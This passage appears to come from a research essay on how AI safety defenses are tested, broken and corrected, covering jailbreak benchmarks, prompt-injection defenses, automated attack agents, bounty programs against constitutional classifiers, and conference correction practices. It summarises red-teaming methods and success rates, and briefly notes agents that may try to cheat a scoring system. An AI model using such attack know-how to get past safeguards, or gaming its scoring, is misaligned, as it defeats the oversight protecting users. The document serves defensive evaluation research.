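MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, took a different approach in October 2026 by keeping its attacks secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The techniques come from published work, but the exact prompts are not public. The score is a "resilience gap":

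resilience gap = unsafe answers under attack (%) − unsafe answers without an attack (%).

Across the eight models, 11.08% of answers to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of answers to the jailbreaks. Three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognized the form of a jailbreak and refused whatever it contained, failed to understand the disguised request, or given answers that the automatic grader misread. If the models recognized the form, keeping the test prompts secret did not prevent training on known attacks, because developers can learn to block a technique without seeing those prompts.

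The grader's errors are another problem. On a sample of answers that people had labeled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A grader with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, even if all of them were safe, but the reported totals are 11% and 19%. The rates therefore can't hold for the whole benchmark, and readers can't use them to correct the scores. Maple and colleagues themselves advise against treating the scores as precise.

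The threat model is also narrow. The attacker sends one message and does not adapt to the answer, and the benchmark leaves out AI agents. Maple and colleagues state these limits clearly, but a buyer who sees only the grade "Very Good" might not know about them.

### Keeping the benefits of a fixed test

A fixed test prevents authors from choosing a weak attack. Two teams with the same defense would get nearly the same figure from AutoAttack, however weak their own attacks were. Anyone can repeat the test with a few lines of code using RobustBench's software. A bad result is conclusive, so busy reviewers can reject many weak defenses with little effort, but they make a mistake when they treat a good result as equally conclusive.

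Organizers can release new versions of a benchmark as attacks improve, which makes training on the old version less useful but can also make results harder to compare. On the MLCommons benchmark, the gap for text models was 19.8 points in the 2025 version and 7.57 in 2026. Maple and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and grader had all changed. Running some of the old models on the new version would have shown how much of the drop came from changes to the test. This is easier with open-weight models, since companies can withdraw or alter the models they host.

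Hidden tests stop developers from training on the exact prompts. But unlike with a public test, authors can't run a hidden test on their own defense before submitting a paper, and outsiders can't check how good its attacks were. MLCommons reduces the second problem by letting approved auditors see the evidence. Secrecy also restricts which models the organizers can test. MLCommons left out closed commercial models partly because it couldn't control what the companies hosting them did with the prompts. Its test isn't fully secret yet, because the plain requests come from a public practice set, but it plans to use its private set in later versions.

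To test a defense against attacks that adapt to it, organizers can fix the tasks, the threat model and the attacker's budget, and let the attacks vary, as Jain and colleagues did. Releasing new versions of a benchmark or keeping it secret does not make its attacks adapt. The results of adaptive tests depend on the attacker. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the best single attacking model found 15 distinct successful attacks, while all three together found 25 in three times as many contests. A later, stronger attacker would probably find more, so its results would be comparable with the old ones only if it also attacked the old models.

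RobustBench's two-column format would also work for language models, with one column for the result of a standard attack that anyone can repeat and another for the worst result anyone has found. RobustBench shows the same number in both columns if no other attack has done better than AutoAttack, its standard attack, whether ten teams have tried or none. Listing outside attempts, including failed ones, would show readers how many teams have tried.

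## What happens to a paper after its defense is broken

RobustBench can lower a defense's score when someone finds a better attack, but the paper that introduced the defense usually stays unchanged. In a talk on the 2020 study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr counted about 40 publicly broken white-box defenses. One team had retracted its paper before publication, and another had amended its paper on arXiv. The other 38 or so, about 95%, had no formal correction.

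That count is rough and six years old, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Since then, the honeypot detector's creators have amended their defense, while the Circuit Breakers paper has kept its original claim.

### Why the published version rarely changes

Journal editors can attach a correction to a paper or force a retraction. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the big machine-learning conferences have nobody in this role, and generally have no way for authors or outsiders to add a correction. They found nothing in NeurIPS's 2025 guides that could compel authors to withdraw an accepted paper. They say authors rarely withdraw one voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake.

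For 2026, NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes to a paper for a short time after the conference. It can revoke a paper's publication status if the authors broke its code of ethics, or if none of them registered and presented the paper in person. Its handbook sets out no procedure for a paper whose defense doesn't work.

ICML requires authors to correct or retract a paper if they discover significant errors before the final version comes out. A similar rule might have applied to the ICLR 2018 defenses, which Athalye and colleagues broke three days after acceptance. It would not cover most of the language-model defenses broken in October 2025, because their papers were already published. Authors can still replace the preprint, but the conference's copy stays the same, and readers may find either version.

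Winning an award doesn't make a paper more likely to be corrected. ICML named *Privacy for Free* an Outstanding Paper in 2022 for its claim that a way of condensing training data could produce accurate models that also protect privacy. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied in a preprint that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, critics often have to rely on preprints, blog posts and social media, where no independent expert has checked their work. The original authors can then point to their paper's peer review and wait for the criticism to be forgotten.

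ICLR's public comments are the closest thing to an official channel, but Schaeffer and colleagues think they have little influence. In one example, Schaeffer commented that a submission to ICLR 2025 had suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected the paper but was overruled, and ICLR selected it for a Spotlight, a distinction for its better papers. This is only one side's account, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that such stories probably have another side.

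### Why breaks come in batches

Because a single break earns little credit, attackers tend to publish several together, as Zhan and colleagues did with eight.

Reviewers' reason for this preference is understandable. Most breaks use methods that were public before the defense was, so the defense could have been tested against them, but a paper about one break often contains little that is new, which makes it hard to publish. Schaeffer and colleagues add that reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism, and occasionally have ties to it. In a case outside security, a researcher found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival. He said the field would not value a paper about this, and described it only on Twitter.

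Attackers get around the problem by offering a general lesson along with their attacks. *Advice on performing adversarial example defense evaluations* (2018), the slides for a talk on the ICLR 2018 study, describes the attacks as about half of the paper. The talk covered the other half, which was about how to evaluate defenses. Breaking several defenses at once also makes the lesson more convincing, since a single failure could be due to bad luck or a careless team.

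Publishing several breaks together delays the earlier ones. Suppose a team finishes one break every m weeks and publishes when it has n of them. The first break is then delayed by (n − 1) × m weeks, and the average delay is half that. With twelve defenses and two weeks per break, the first is delayed by 22 weeks and the average delay is 11. Large teams attack several defenses in parallel, so their delays are probably shorter.

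Many single breaks become public, usually as short preprints or posts, as with the honeypot detector and Sabre, but others leave no record. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had also broken about a dozen unpublished defenses. Those may have been his most useful breaks, if they stopped anyone from publishing or relying on those defenses.

### From preprint to proceedings

Nasr and colleagues posted their paper on attacks against twelve defenses on 10 October 2025. They presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium, which opened 306 days later, on 12 August 2026. The symposium had two submission cycles, and the paper could have gone through either.

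| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Submission deadline | 26 August 2025, 45 days before the preprint | 5 February 2026, 118 days after it |
| Decision | 4 December 2025, 55 days after the preprint | 14 May 2026, 216 days after it |

The attacks were public during the wait, since USENIX lets authors post preprints and give talks during review, but the delay affected whether later papers had to compare against them. Under ICLR's 2026 rule, applied to the 2027 conference's deadline of 25 September 2026, authors would not have to compare their work with preprints or with anything a peer-reviewed venue published from 25 July onwards. If the paper counts as published on the day the symposium opened, it came out 18 days after that date. Authors submitting a new prompt-injection defense would then not have had to compare it with the best-known attack paper in their field, which had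 appeared 350 days before the deadline. Reviewers could still have used the attacks as evidence against a claim of robustness.

### Telling the authors first

Attackers commonly contact a defense's authors before publishing a break, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020 and Carlini did with Sabre.

In software security, advance notice gives a company time to repair a product people are using. For this reason, NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability in a system to follow the owner's disclosure procedures. Many academic defenses protect no real system, so there is nothing to repair. Notice is still useful because the defense's authors are most likely to spot a mistake in the attack, such as a wrong setting or an outdated copy of the code.

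Attackers sometimes make mistakes too. In a published refutation, Zhang and colleagues at first claimed that *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, an image-classifier defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, was not robust. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Zhang's group later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

The custom works less well when authors respond with a new version of the defense. Sabre's authors did this twice, and each new version needed another attack. Meanwhile, readers of the original paper didn't know about the problem. A short, fixed notice period would give authors time to check an attack without letting them delay its publication. Attackers could publish the break of the original version on time and address the revised one separately.

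### How a reader would find out

A reader who finds a defense in a conference's proceedings has to search elsewhere to learn whether it has been broken, and may not know to look. Researchers have tried to help by keeping public registers. RobustML, a community website, was meant to list defenses' claims alongside later attacks on them. RobustBench does part of this, but only for the kinds of image classifier it accepts.

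The size of the literature makes a complete register hard to maintain. Carlini kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that reached 13,697 entries, and a continuation at Waseda University had added 2,806 more by September 2026. The list covers attacks as well as defenses and gives titles and authors, but it doesn't record which defenses were broken. A program can gather titles, but someone has to read each paper to record what it claims, under which threat model, and whether a later attack stayed within it, and that work earns even less credit than breaking a defense.

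There is little evidence on whether researchers keep citing broken defenses as if they worked. Schaeffer and colleagues offer a comparison from a related debate. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argued that models err on altered images because they rely on real patterns that people don't notice. A critique in the online journal Distill, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, has 2% as many citations, so most papers that cite the original don't cite the critique.

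This shows how few readers a critique can reach, but not that the other readers were misled. People cite an influential paper for many reasons, and they may cite a defense because it failed. To find out whether readers were misled, someone would have to collect the sentences that cite each defense after it was broken and sort them by whether they describe it as working, describe it as broken, or just mention it. No published study appears to have done this.

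Schaeffer and colleagues also describe an error that spread into later work. A well-known OpenAI paper on summarizing text presented an upper bound as an exact formula, and other researchers used the formula in their own studies. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked how much correcting the error would change those studies' results.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to set up a separate "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own reviewing standards. They argue that fixing peer review is unrealistic, since reviewers are unpaid, too few are qualified, and finding a deep flaw usually takes longer than the few weeks they have. The track would let people who care about a result examine it for as long as they need.

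The track would accept failed reproductions as well as challenges to a paper's assumptions, methods, analysis or conclusions. Researchers could criticize their own earlier papers or other people's. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. This matters for defenses. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the reported accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training before they broke it, so the paper would have passed a check that only repeated the original experiment.

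A critique could also address a defense that makes no testable claim. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. Its creators called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could write a paper that broke it.

Reviewers would judge a submission on four criteria. It has to present rigorous evidence and address something central to the original paper, so complaints about missing credit or small details would not qualify. It should be constructive and criticize the research rather than the people. It should also be significant, which depends on how influential the original paper was and how much the critique changes what researchers believe.

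The original authors could respond and would probably have a special role in the review. Reviewing might not be anonymous on both sides, because the evidence can include public exchanges between the two teams. The conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper, as a journal does with a correction. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote a sample submission about a paper that ICLR 2025 had chosen for a talk. They concluded that the paper's evidence did not support its central claim.

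One objection is that conferences already accept important refutations. Research on AI defenses supports this objection better than most fields do, since ICML accepted the 2018 study and NeurIPS accepted the 2020 one. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time in review, and that an ordinary paper is not linked to the work it criticizes. Their reply is most persuasive for papers that break a single defense, which seldom reach a main conference.

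Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, and they rely on the four criteria and the authors' right of reply to keep these out. They also accept that a refutation can be wrong, using the refutation of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* as their example, and propose strict reviewing, possibly with several rounds between critics and authors. They admit that much of their case rests on anecdotes and personal experience, because there is little peer-reviewed research on what happens to criticism after publication.

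Under the track's significance criterion, a researcher could expect credit for breaking Circuit Breakers alone, because many researchers knew and used it, but probably not for breaking an obscure defense. Most of the defenses that nobody has attacked would therefore stay unattacked.

### What conferences have adopted

Schaeffer and colleagues published their proposal in the NeurIPS position paper track in 2025. No major machine-learning conference appears to have adopted it as written, but NeurIPS made two related changes for 2026.

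The first was a new category in its main track. NeurIPS (2026) asked authors to choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results", and told reviewers to interpret the usual criteria differently for each. The reviewing guidelines require a negative result to contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question (NeurIPS, 2026). The paper must also go deeper than reporting that an experiment failed, although it doesn't have to offer a solution.

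A paper on one broken defense would struggle to meet these requirements, because after a decade of breaks, another surprises few experts. A paper explaining why a whole family of defenses fails would have a better chance. NeurIPS's two examples of suitable papers are similarly general. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other shows that standard theories can't explain why neural networks work on new data.

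A team whose own defense fails can now submit its paper to this category too, provided it can explain the failure and the explanation is unexpected. But authors can't change a paper's type after submission, so if a reviewer breaks a defense submitted as an ordinary paper, its authors can't ask NeurIPS to judge the paper as a negative result instead.

The second change is closer to the proposal. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began at ICLR 2018, would become an official track. A paper must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which reviews submissions year-round. A committee then checks only whether it suits the track. The organizers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation, and welcome papers that test the limits of a published claim. They don't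 mention linking these papers to the originals or letting the original authors reply formally. The track's first papers will be presented at the conference opening in Sydney on 6 December 2026, so it is too early to say how many concern defenses.

Security researchers can also submit to USENIX, which invites replication papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results" and requires authors to share their code when they submit or explain why they can't. Machine learning papers must also be relevant to systems security more broadly, which could exclude an attack on a defense for small test images.

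| | What it accepts | How a paper gets in | Would a break of one defense qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutations track (proposed) | Challenges to published claims | Special review, with a role for the original authors | Yes, if the defense is influential |
| NeurIPS Negative Results | Surprising findings on important questions | Main-track review with adapted criteria | Only with a wider, unexpected lesson |
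| NeurIPS reproducibility track | Tests of published claims, whatever the outcome | Acceptance by TMLR, then a short check | Probably, if it tests the paper's specific claims |
| USENIX replication papers | Work that confirms, refutes or refines earlier results | Ordinary review | Yes, if it matters to systems security |

### The case against formal correction

Reviewing refutations would add a small amount of work for conferences that are already short of reviewers. If a track received 100 submissions and gave each four reviews, it would need 400 reviews, about 0.5% of the 76,139 that ICLR reviewers wrote for 2026. But the work would fall to reviewers who understand attacks, whom conferences can least spare.

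A break is easier to check than a defense because the reviewer doesn't have to consider whether a stronger attack exists. For an image classifier, the attacker can supply the altered images, and a reviewer can run a program to confirm that each change is within the limit and that the defended model misclassifies the image. It is harder to confirm that the attacker used the right version of the defense. With language models, someone also has to judge whether the answers are harmful, which takes longer.

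Formal refutations could also make the field more hostile. A student whose first paper is officially refuted may suffer more than an established laboratory would, even if the mistake was honest. The present system can be harsh too, since arguments on social media can turn personal and depend on who has more followers. A reviewed critique with a right of reply would probably be fairer to the student, but it would also be permanent.

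The best argument against retraction is that broken defenses can still be useful. Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA by studying defenses that failed. ME-Net and Circuit Breakers kept some of their benefit after they were broken. The original measurements are often correct too, because the defense did stop the attacks its authors tried. Retracting such papers would discourage authors from sharing code that others could use to break their defenses.

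Retraction makes more sense when the results can't be right, as with some of Sabre's figures. For most broken defenses, a linked notice would be enough. The notice for thermometer encoding could state that the encoding alone has 0% accuracy under BPDA at the original limit, and the paper and its code could stay in place.

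## Testing a defense before it is accepted or trusted

A correction reaches readers only after someone has broken the defense, and by then other people may have built on it. A conference or company could avoid this by having someone attack a defense before accepting or relying on it. Whether that is practical depends mostly on how much work an attack takes.

### How long a break takes

The best record of a single attack is Carlini's screen recording of himself partially breaking the honeypot detector. Shan and colleagues built this defense by planting a hidden trigger in a network during training. Searches for adversarial examples then tend to find images that affect the network much as the trigger does, and the detector checks for that resemblance.

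The detector's score was its AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Shan and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attacks, even when those attacks could change the image 6.3 times as much as the threat model allowed.

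The recording lasts two and a half hours and covers two versions of the attack. The first used the same formula as the adaptive attack that Shan and colleagues had tried, and it lowered the AUC to 0.46. Carlini could not explain why their attack had failed. His improved version lowered the AUC to 0.02, meaning the detector nearly always rated the normal image as more suspicious than the attacked one.

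Carlini adds that two and a half hours is not unusual, and that the attacks on the thirteen defenses of 2020 took about as long. Thirteen such attacks would take about 33 hours, but he says the project took four researchers two months. If they worked on it full-time, that is about 1,360 hours, or 105 per defense. That time also included choosing the defenses, contacting the authors and writing the paper, and the researchers may have had other work. A reasonable range for one image-classifier defense is therefore between two and a half hours and three weeks.

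Language models can take longer to break, but not always. In his 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the older model and more than seven hours to jailbreak the newer one. The comparison is rough because a public attack already known to the team worked on the older model.

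Conferences spend three to five months reviewing a paper, which is plenty of time for attacks like these. But reviewers are short of the expertise and time to run them, which also leads them to accept weak tests. Carlini also had help from Shan and colleagues, who gave him their code early and discussed the defense with him. An anonymous reviewer can only ask questions through the conference's website and may not have any code to run.

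A conference could pay experts to attack defenses before it accepts the papers. Attacking the defenses in all 75 papers from the earlier example would take between 190 and 7,900 hours. Testing only the 20 or so that the conference was about to accept would take between 50 and 2,100 hours, or at most a little over a year's work for one person. A conference with tens of thousands of submissions could afford that, but it would still have to find the experts.

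### Agents that attack image classifiers

AI agents might do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench*, the source of the rough count of defenses, was built to test whether they can. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a defense's paper and code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change them. To succeed, the agent had to alter the images so that the defended classifier's accuracy fell to less than half its normal level.

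The test had 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 exercises from a course on attacking defenses. The exercises use ideas from real papers, with the code rewritten to be easy to follow. In March 2025, the best agent on the real defenses, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21% of them. A different agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was best on the exercises and broke 75% of them, but it broke only 13% of the real defenses.

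Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four stages, which show where the agents got stuck. The Claude 3.7 agent got 31 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form. It obtained gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13, and broke 11 with a full attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of a popular software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

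The agents were also worst at the task most relevant to past failures, getting around misleading gradients. They never found the right way to do it, although the remedies had been public since 2018. Giving an agent a paper that broke the defense didn't help much.

By the time ICML published the benchmark in July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had tested newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and the best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. Most of the 2025 attempts failed at working with other people's code, and agents have since become much better at that, so they could probably break well over 37% of the real defenses now.

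### Agents that attack language models

In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and asked for better ones. The agents wrote a new method, tested it within a fixed computing budget, looked at the result and tried again. People could step in if an agent got stuck or tried to cheat the scoring.

The agent's best method got harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens text for other models, 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Against a large version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, the success rates were 100% and 82%, even though the agent had developed its method on other models. This second test was easier than hijacking an agent because the model only had to print a specified word.

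Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing attacks. Agents that began with a single old method did much worse, even with internet access. Combining and tuning known attacks is still useful for testing, because careful use of them would have exposed most of the defenses described so far. *Claudini* proposes that such automated research become the minimum standard for testing a defense.

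*Claudini*'s attacks require access to the model's internals. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced an automated test that relies only on whether each attempt succeeds. A language model uses the results so far to infer the likely type of defense and write another injection. Ma and colleagues tested ten prompt-injection defenses this way. Five of them had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks near zero on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and AutoDojo got past four of the five. Against PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. The exception was Progent, the permission checker that had also held up in the small test by Narisetty and colleagues.

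The attack by Nasr and colleagues beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios on a different model. Ma and colleagues point out that such attacks often involved a person, which makes them hard to repeat on every new defense. A cheap test like AutoDojo is somewhat weaker, but anyone can run it.

Authors have begun using AutoDojo on their own defenses. *CoDeL* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.1% for its defense, compared with 18.9% for MetaSecAlign. *APEX* (2026) also tried AutoDojo, but found that it barely improved on the original attacks against the model in use and left it out of the reported adaptive tests. The paper explains this openly and warns that the finding applies only to that attack and model. But authors still decide which tests to include in their evaluations, which they could not do if a conference ran the same test on every submission.

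An automated or handwritten attack may fail simply because it is weak. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested handwritten adaptive injections on three recent models, with success rates between 2.1% and 5.6%, and concluded that attacks are lagging behind defenses. The 2.1% rate was for GPT-5 Mini, yet the search by Nasr and colleagues had succeeded against that model in 75% of scenarios when it had no added defense. The tasks differed, but most of the gap probably comes from how hard each team attacked.

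Automation can also find many failures in well-defended models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran automated jailbreaks against three Anthropic models without a human expert. It counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judging models, each from a different company, agreed. The three models resisted most attacks but still gave 1,315, 620 and 1,282 harmful answers. Their weaknesses hardly overlapped, so a test that found nothing wrong with one model would be weak evidence that another was safe.

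### Running the tests on submissions

A conference could afford to run agents like these. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, and one machine could attack all 75 defenses in 24 to 56 hours. At the higher price, testing 75 submissions would cost about $280. A conference could spend a hundred times as much on stronger agents and more attempts, and cost still wouldn't be a serious objection.

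The bigger obstacle is that much of the code is missing or won't run. A conference that wanted automated tests would have to ask for a working copy of the defense, packaged with the right software versions, and a threat model precise enough for a program to check whether an attack stayed within it. Authors who claim robustness should be able to provide both, though this would be harder for a team whose defense relies on a commercial model that may change before the review ends.

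A successful attack on an image classifier is easy to verify, so it would give reviewers solid evidence against a defense's claim, whether a person or a program produced it. Jailbreaks are harder to verify, and a person should read a sample of the model's answers before a conference rejects a paper because of them.

A pass would mean much less than a failure. Suppose that 90 of 100 submitted defenses can be broken, and that the agent breaks 37% of those and none of the sound ones. It would break 33 defenses, and 57 of the 67 that passed would still be breakable. That is 85%, hardly better than the 90% before the test. The test would still be useful because reviewers would no longer have to argue about the 33 broken defenses.

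Authors could also run the same agent before submission until their defense passed. This would remove many weak defenses but make a pass even less informative. The conference could respond by adding attackers that authors have not seen, and by publishing which model ran the attacks and how many attempts it had. Those details can decide the result, as they did in the tests by Jain and colleagues.

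### Public challenges

A company or research group can also invite the public to attack a defense. Madry and colleagues did this in 2017 with their adversarially trained networks, and years of attacks have lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only a few percentage points. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest later invited people to write messages to a simulated e-mail assistant that would make it act against its user's wishes.

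The most thoroughly documented case is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask a model and what it answers. Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden subjects, has a model generate examples of both, and trains the filters on them. The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that each get detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions, such as those about chemical weapons.

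Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a public test in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of them found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a cheaper version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

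The second test was an online demonstration with eight questions, open from 3 to 10 February 2025. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. By then 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours on the test. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

The demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally update them after spotting an attack. But attackers had only a week, and Anthropic didn't announce the main prizes until the third day.

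Anthropic had said that the classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak, and claimed that those that got through would take far more effort to find, so the result was not strictly a break. A successful attack does not disprove the claim about effort, and thousands of hours of recorded attempts are good evidence for it.

### What later versions of the classifiers showed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported tests of four versions of their defense in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They counted an answer as sufficiently detailed if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. An attack that got such answers to more than five of eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability, and one that got them to all eight counted as universal.

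| Version | Model protected | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty program |
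| Final version | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | None |

The final version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. It cost far less to run than the other versions and refused only 0.05% of ordinary requests.

These figures are encouraging, but the evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks. At the earlier design's rate of discovery, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries. Even if the new version were no better, they would find one or none about 12% of the time, assuming each query had an equal and independent chance of success. Real queries come in long connected series, so the comparison is even less certain. The protected models also changed between versions, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because the filters provide most of the protection.

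A defense can survive a large bounty program and still be breakable. Participants in the bounty program for the two-stage filter found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that outside experts did find some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. A company that had relied on the bounty alone would have believed that no one could find a universal jailbreak.

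In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that it believes was the first to succeed against constitutional classifiers. The institute says it has jailbroken every model it has tested, but that some safeguards have become much harder to beat. Davies credits this to deliberate work by companies, since general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks.

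That work has focused on a few subjects. On one model, his team took about five hours to get answers about biological weapons and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A challenge about chemical weapons is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles fraud or harassment.

The word "universal" also limits what the tests cover. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model, and that it described a jailbreak that had led to US government action as potentially "narrow". Both statements can be true, because a model with no known universal jailbreak can still have narrower ones.

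### How cryptographers wait

Cryptographers ask for much longer testing. They publish a new scheme in full, let everyone attack it for years, and recommend it only if it survives. NIST's competition for schemes that can withstand quantum computers, which Bernstein followed, accepted submissions until November 2017 and produced its first standards in August 2024.

Two schemes broken in 2022 show why the wait was worthwhile. Rainbow was one of three signature schemes in the final round. In February, Ward Beullens showed that he could recover a key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. SIKE, an encryption scheme, fell in July to an attack that took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Because NIST had not standardized either scheme, few people depended on them.

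The same two cases show that surviving for a few years proves little. Researchers had been able to attack both schemes in the competition for more than four years. NIST had moved SIKE into a further round of study only weeks before it was broken. An organization with a three-year waiting period would have approved both.

A new kind of attacker can also find weaknesses that earlier ones missed. HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had survived two years of expert review there. In 2026, an Anthropic researcher who was not a specialist in the subject used Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain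 its intended security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

Many years of use do not prove that a defense is secure. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that the weaknesses "have always existed".

### Why AI defenses can't wait as long

A cryptographic scheme comes with an exact statement of what an attacker must do and how much work it should take. When the estimate for HAWK dropped from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, everyone could agree on what had changed and by how much. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can check such an attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. Image classifiers come fairly close to this standard, because the limit ε and the correct label are fixed in advance. Language-model defenses fall further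 short, because whether a jailbreak succeeded can depend on whether a grading model rates an answer as half as detailed as it might have been.

Cryptographers also get earlier warnings because they attack deliberately weakened versions of a cipher to estimate the full version's security margin. AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, scrambles its input in ten rounds in its standard 128-bit form. Mythos found a way to speed up the best attack of its kind on a seven-round version by 200 to 800 times. The attack is still far from practical and doesn't work on the full cipher, but it helps researchers judge the remaining margin. There is no accepted way to weaken a language-model defense for this kind of test, so the first sign of trouble is often a working attack on the complete system.

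The most important difference is that a cipher stays the same while people study it. AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack since then adds to the evidence that it is secure. The four versions of constitutional classifiers protected three different models in about a year, and evidence from one version only partly carries over to the next. If a company waited two years, as HAWK's reviewers did, its customers would have stopped using the model by the time testing finished.

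Change also helps the defender. Anthropic can retrain its filters when someone reports a new jailbreak, while replacing a cipher built into millions of devices takes years. An AI company can therefore reasonably release a defense after weeks of testing if it keeps paying people to attack the defense, reruns old attacks on every new version and doesn't count hours spent attacking earlier versions as tests of the current one.

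A conference paper can't be updated in this way, but its authors can state exactly what was tested. The claim "robust to prompt injection" will be out of date as soon as someone finds a better attack, while a report that a named version resisted a named attacker for 200 hours will still be true. Readers can then judge how much that result is worth a year later.
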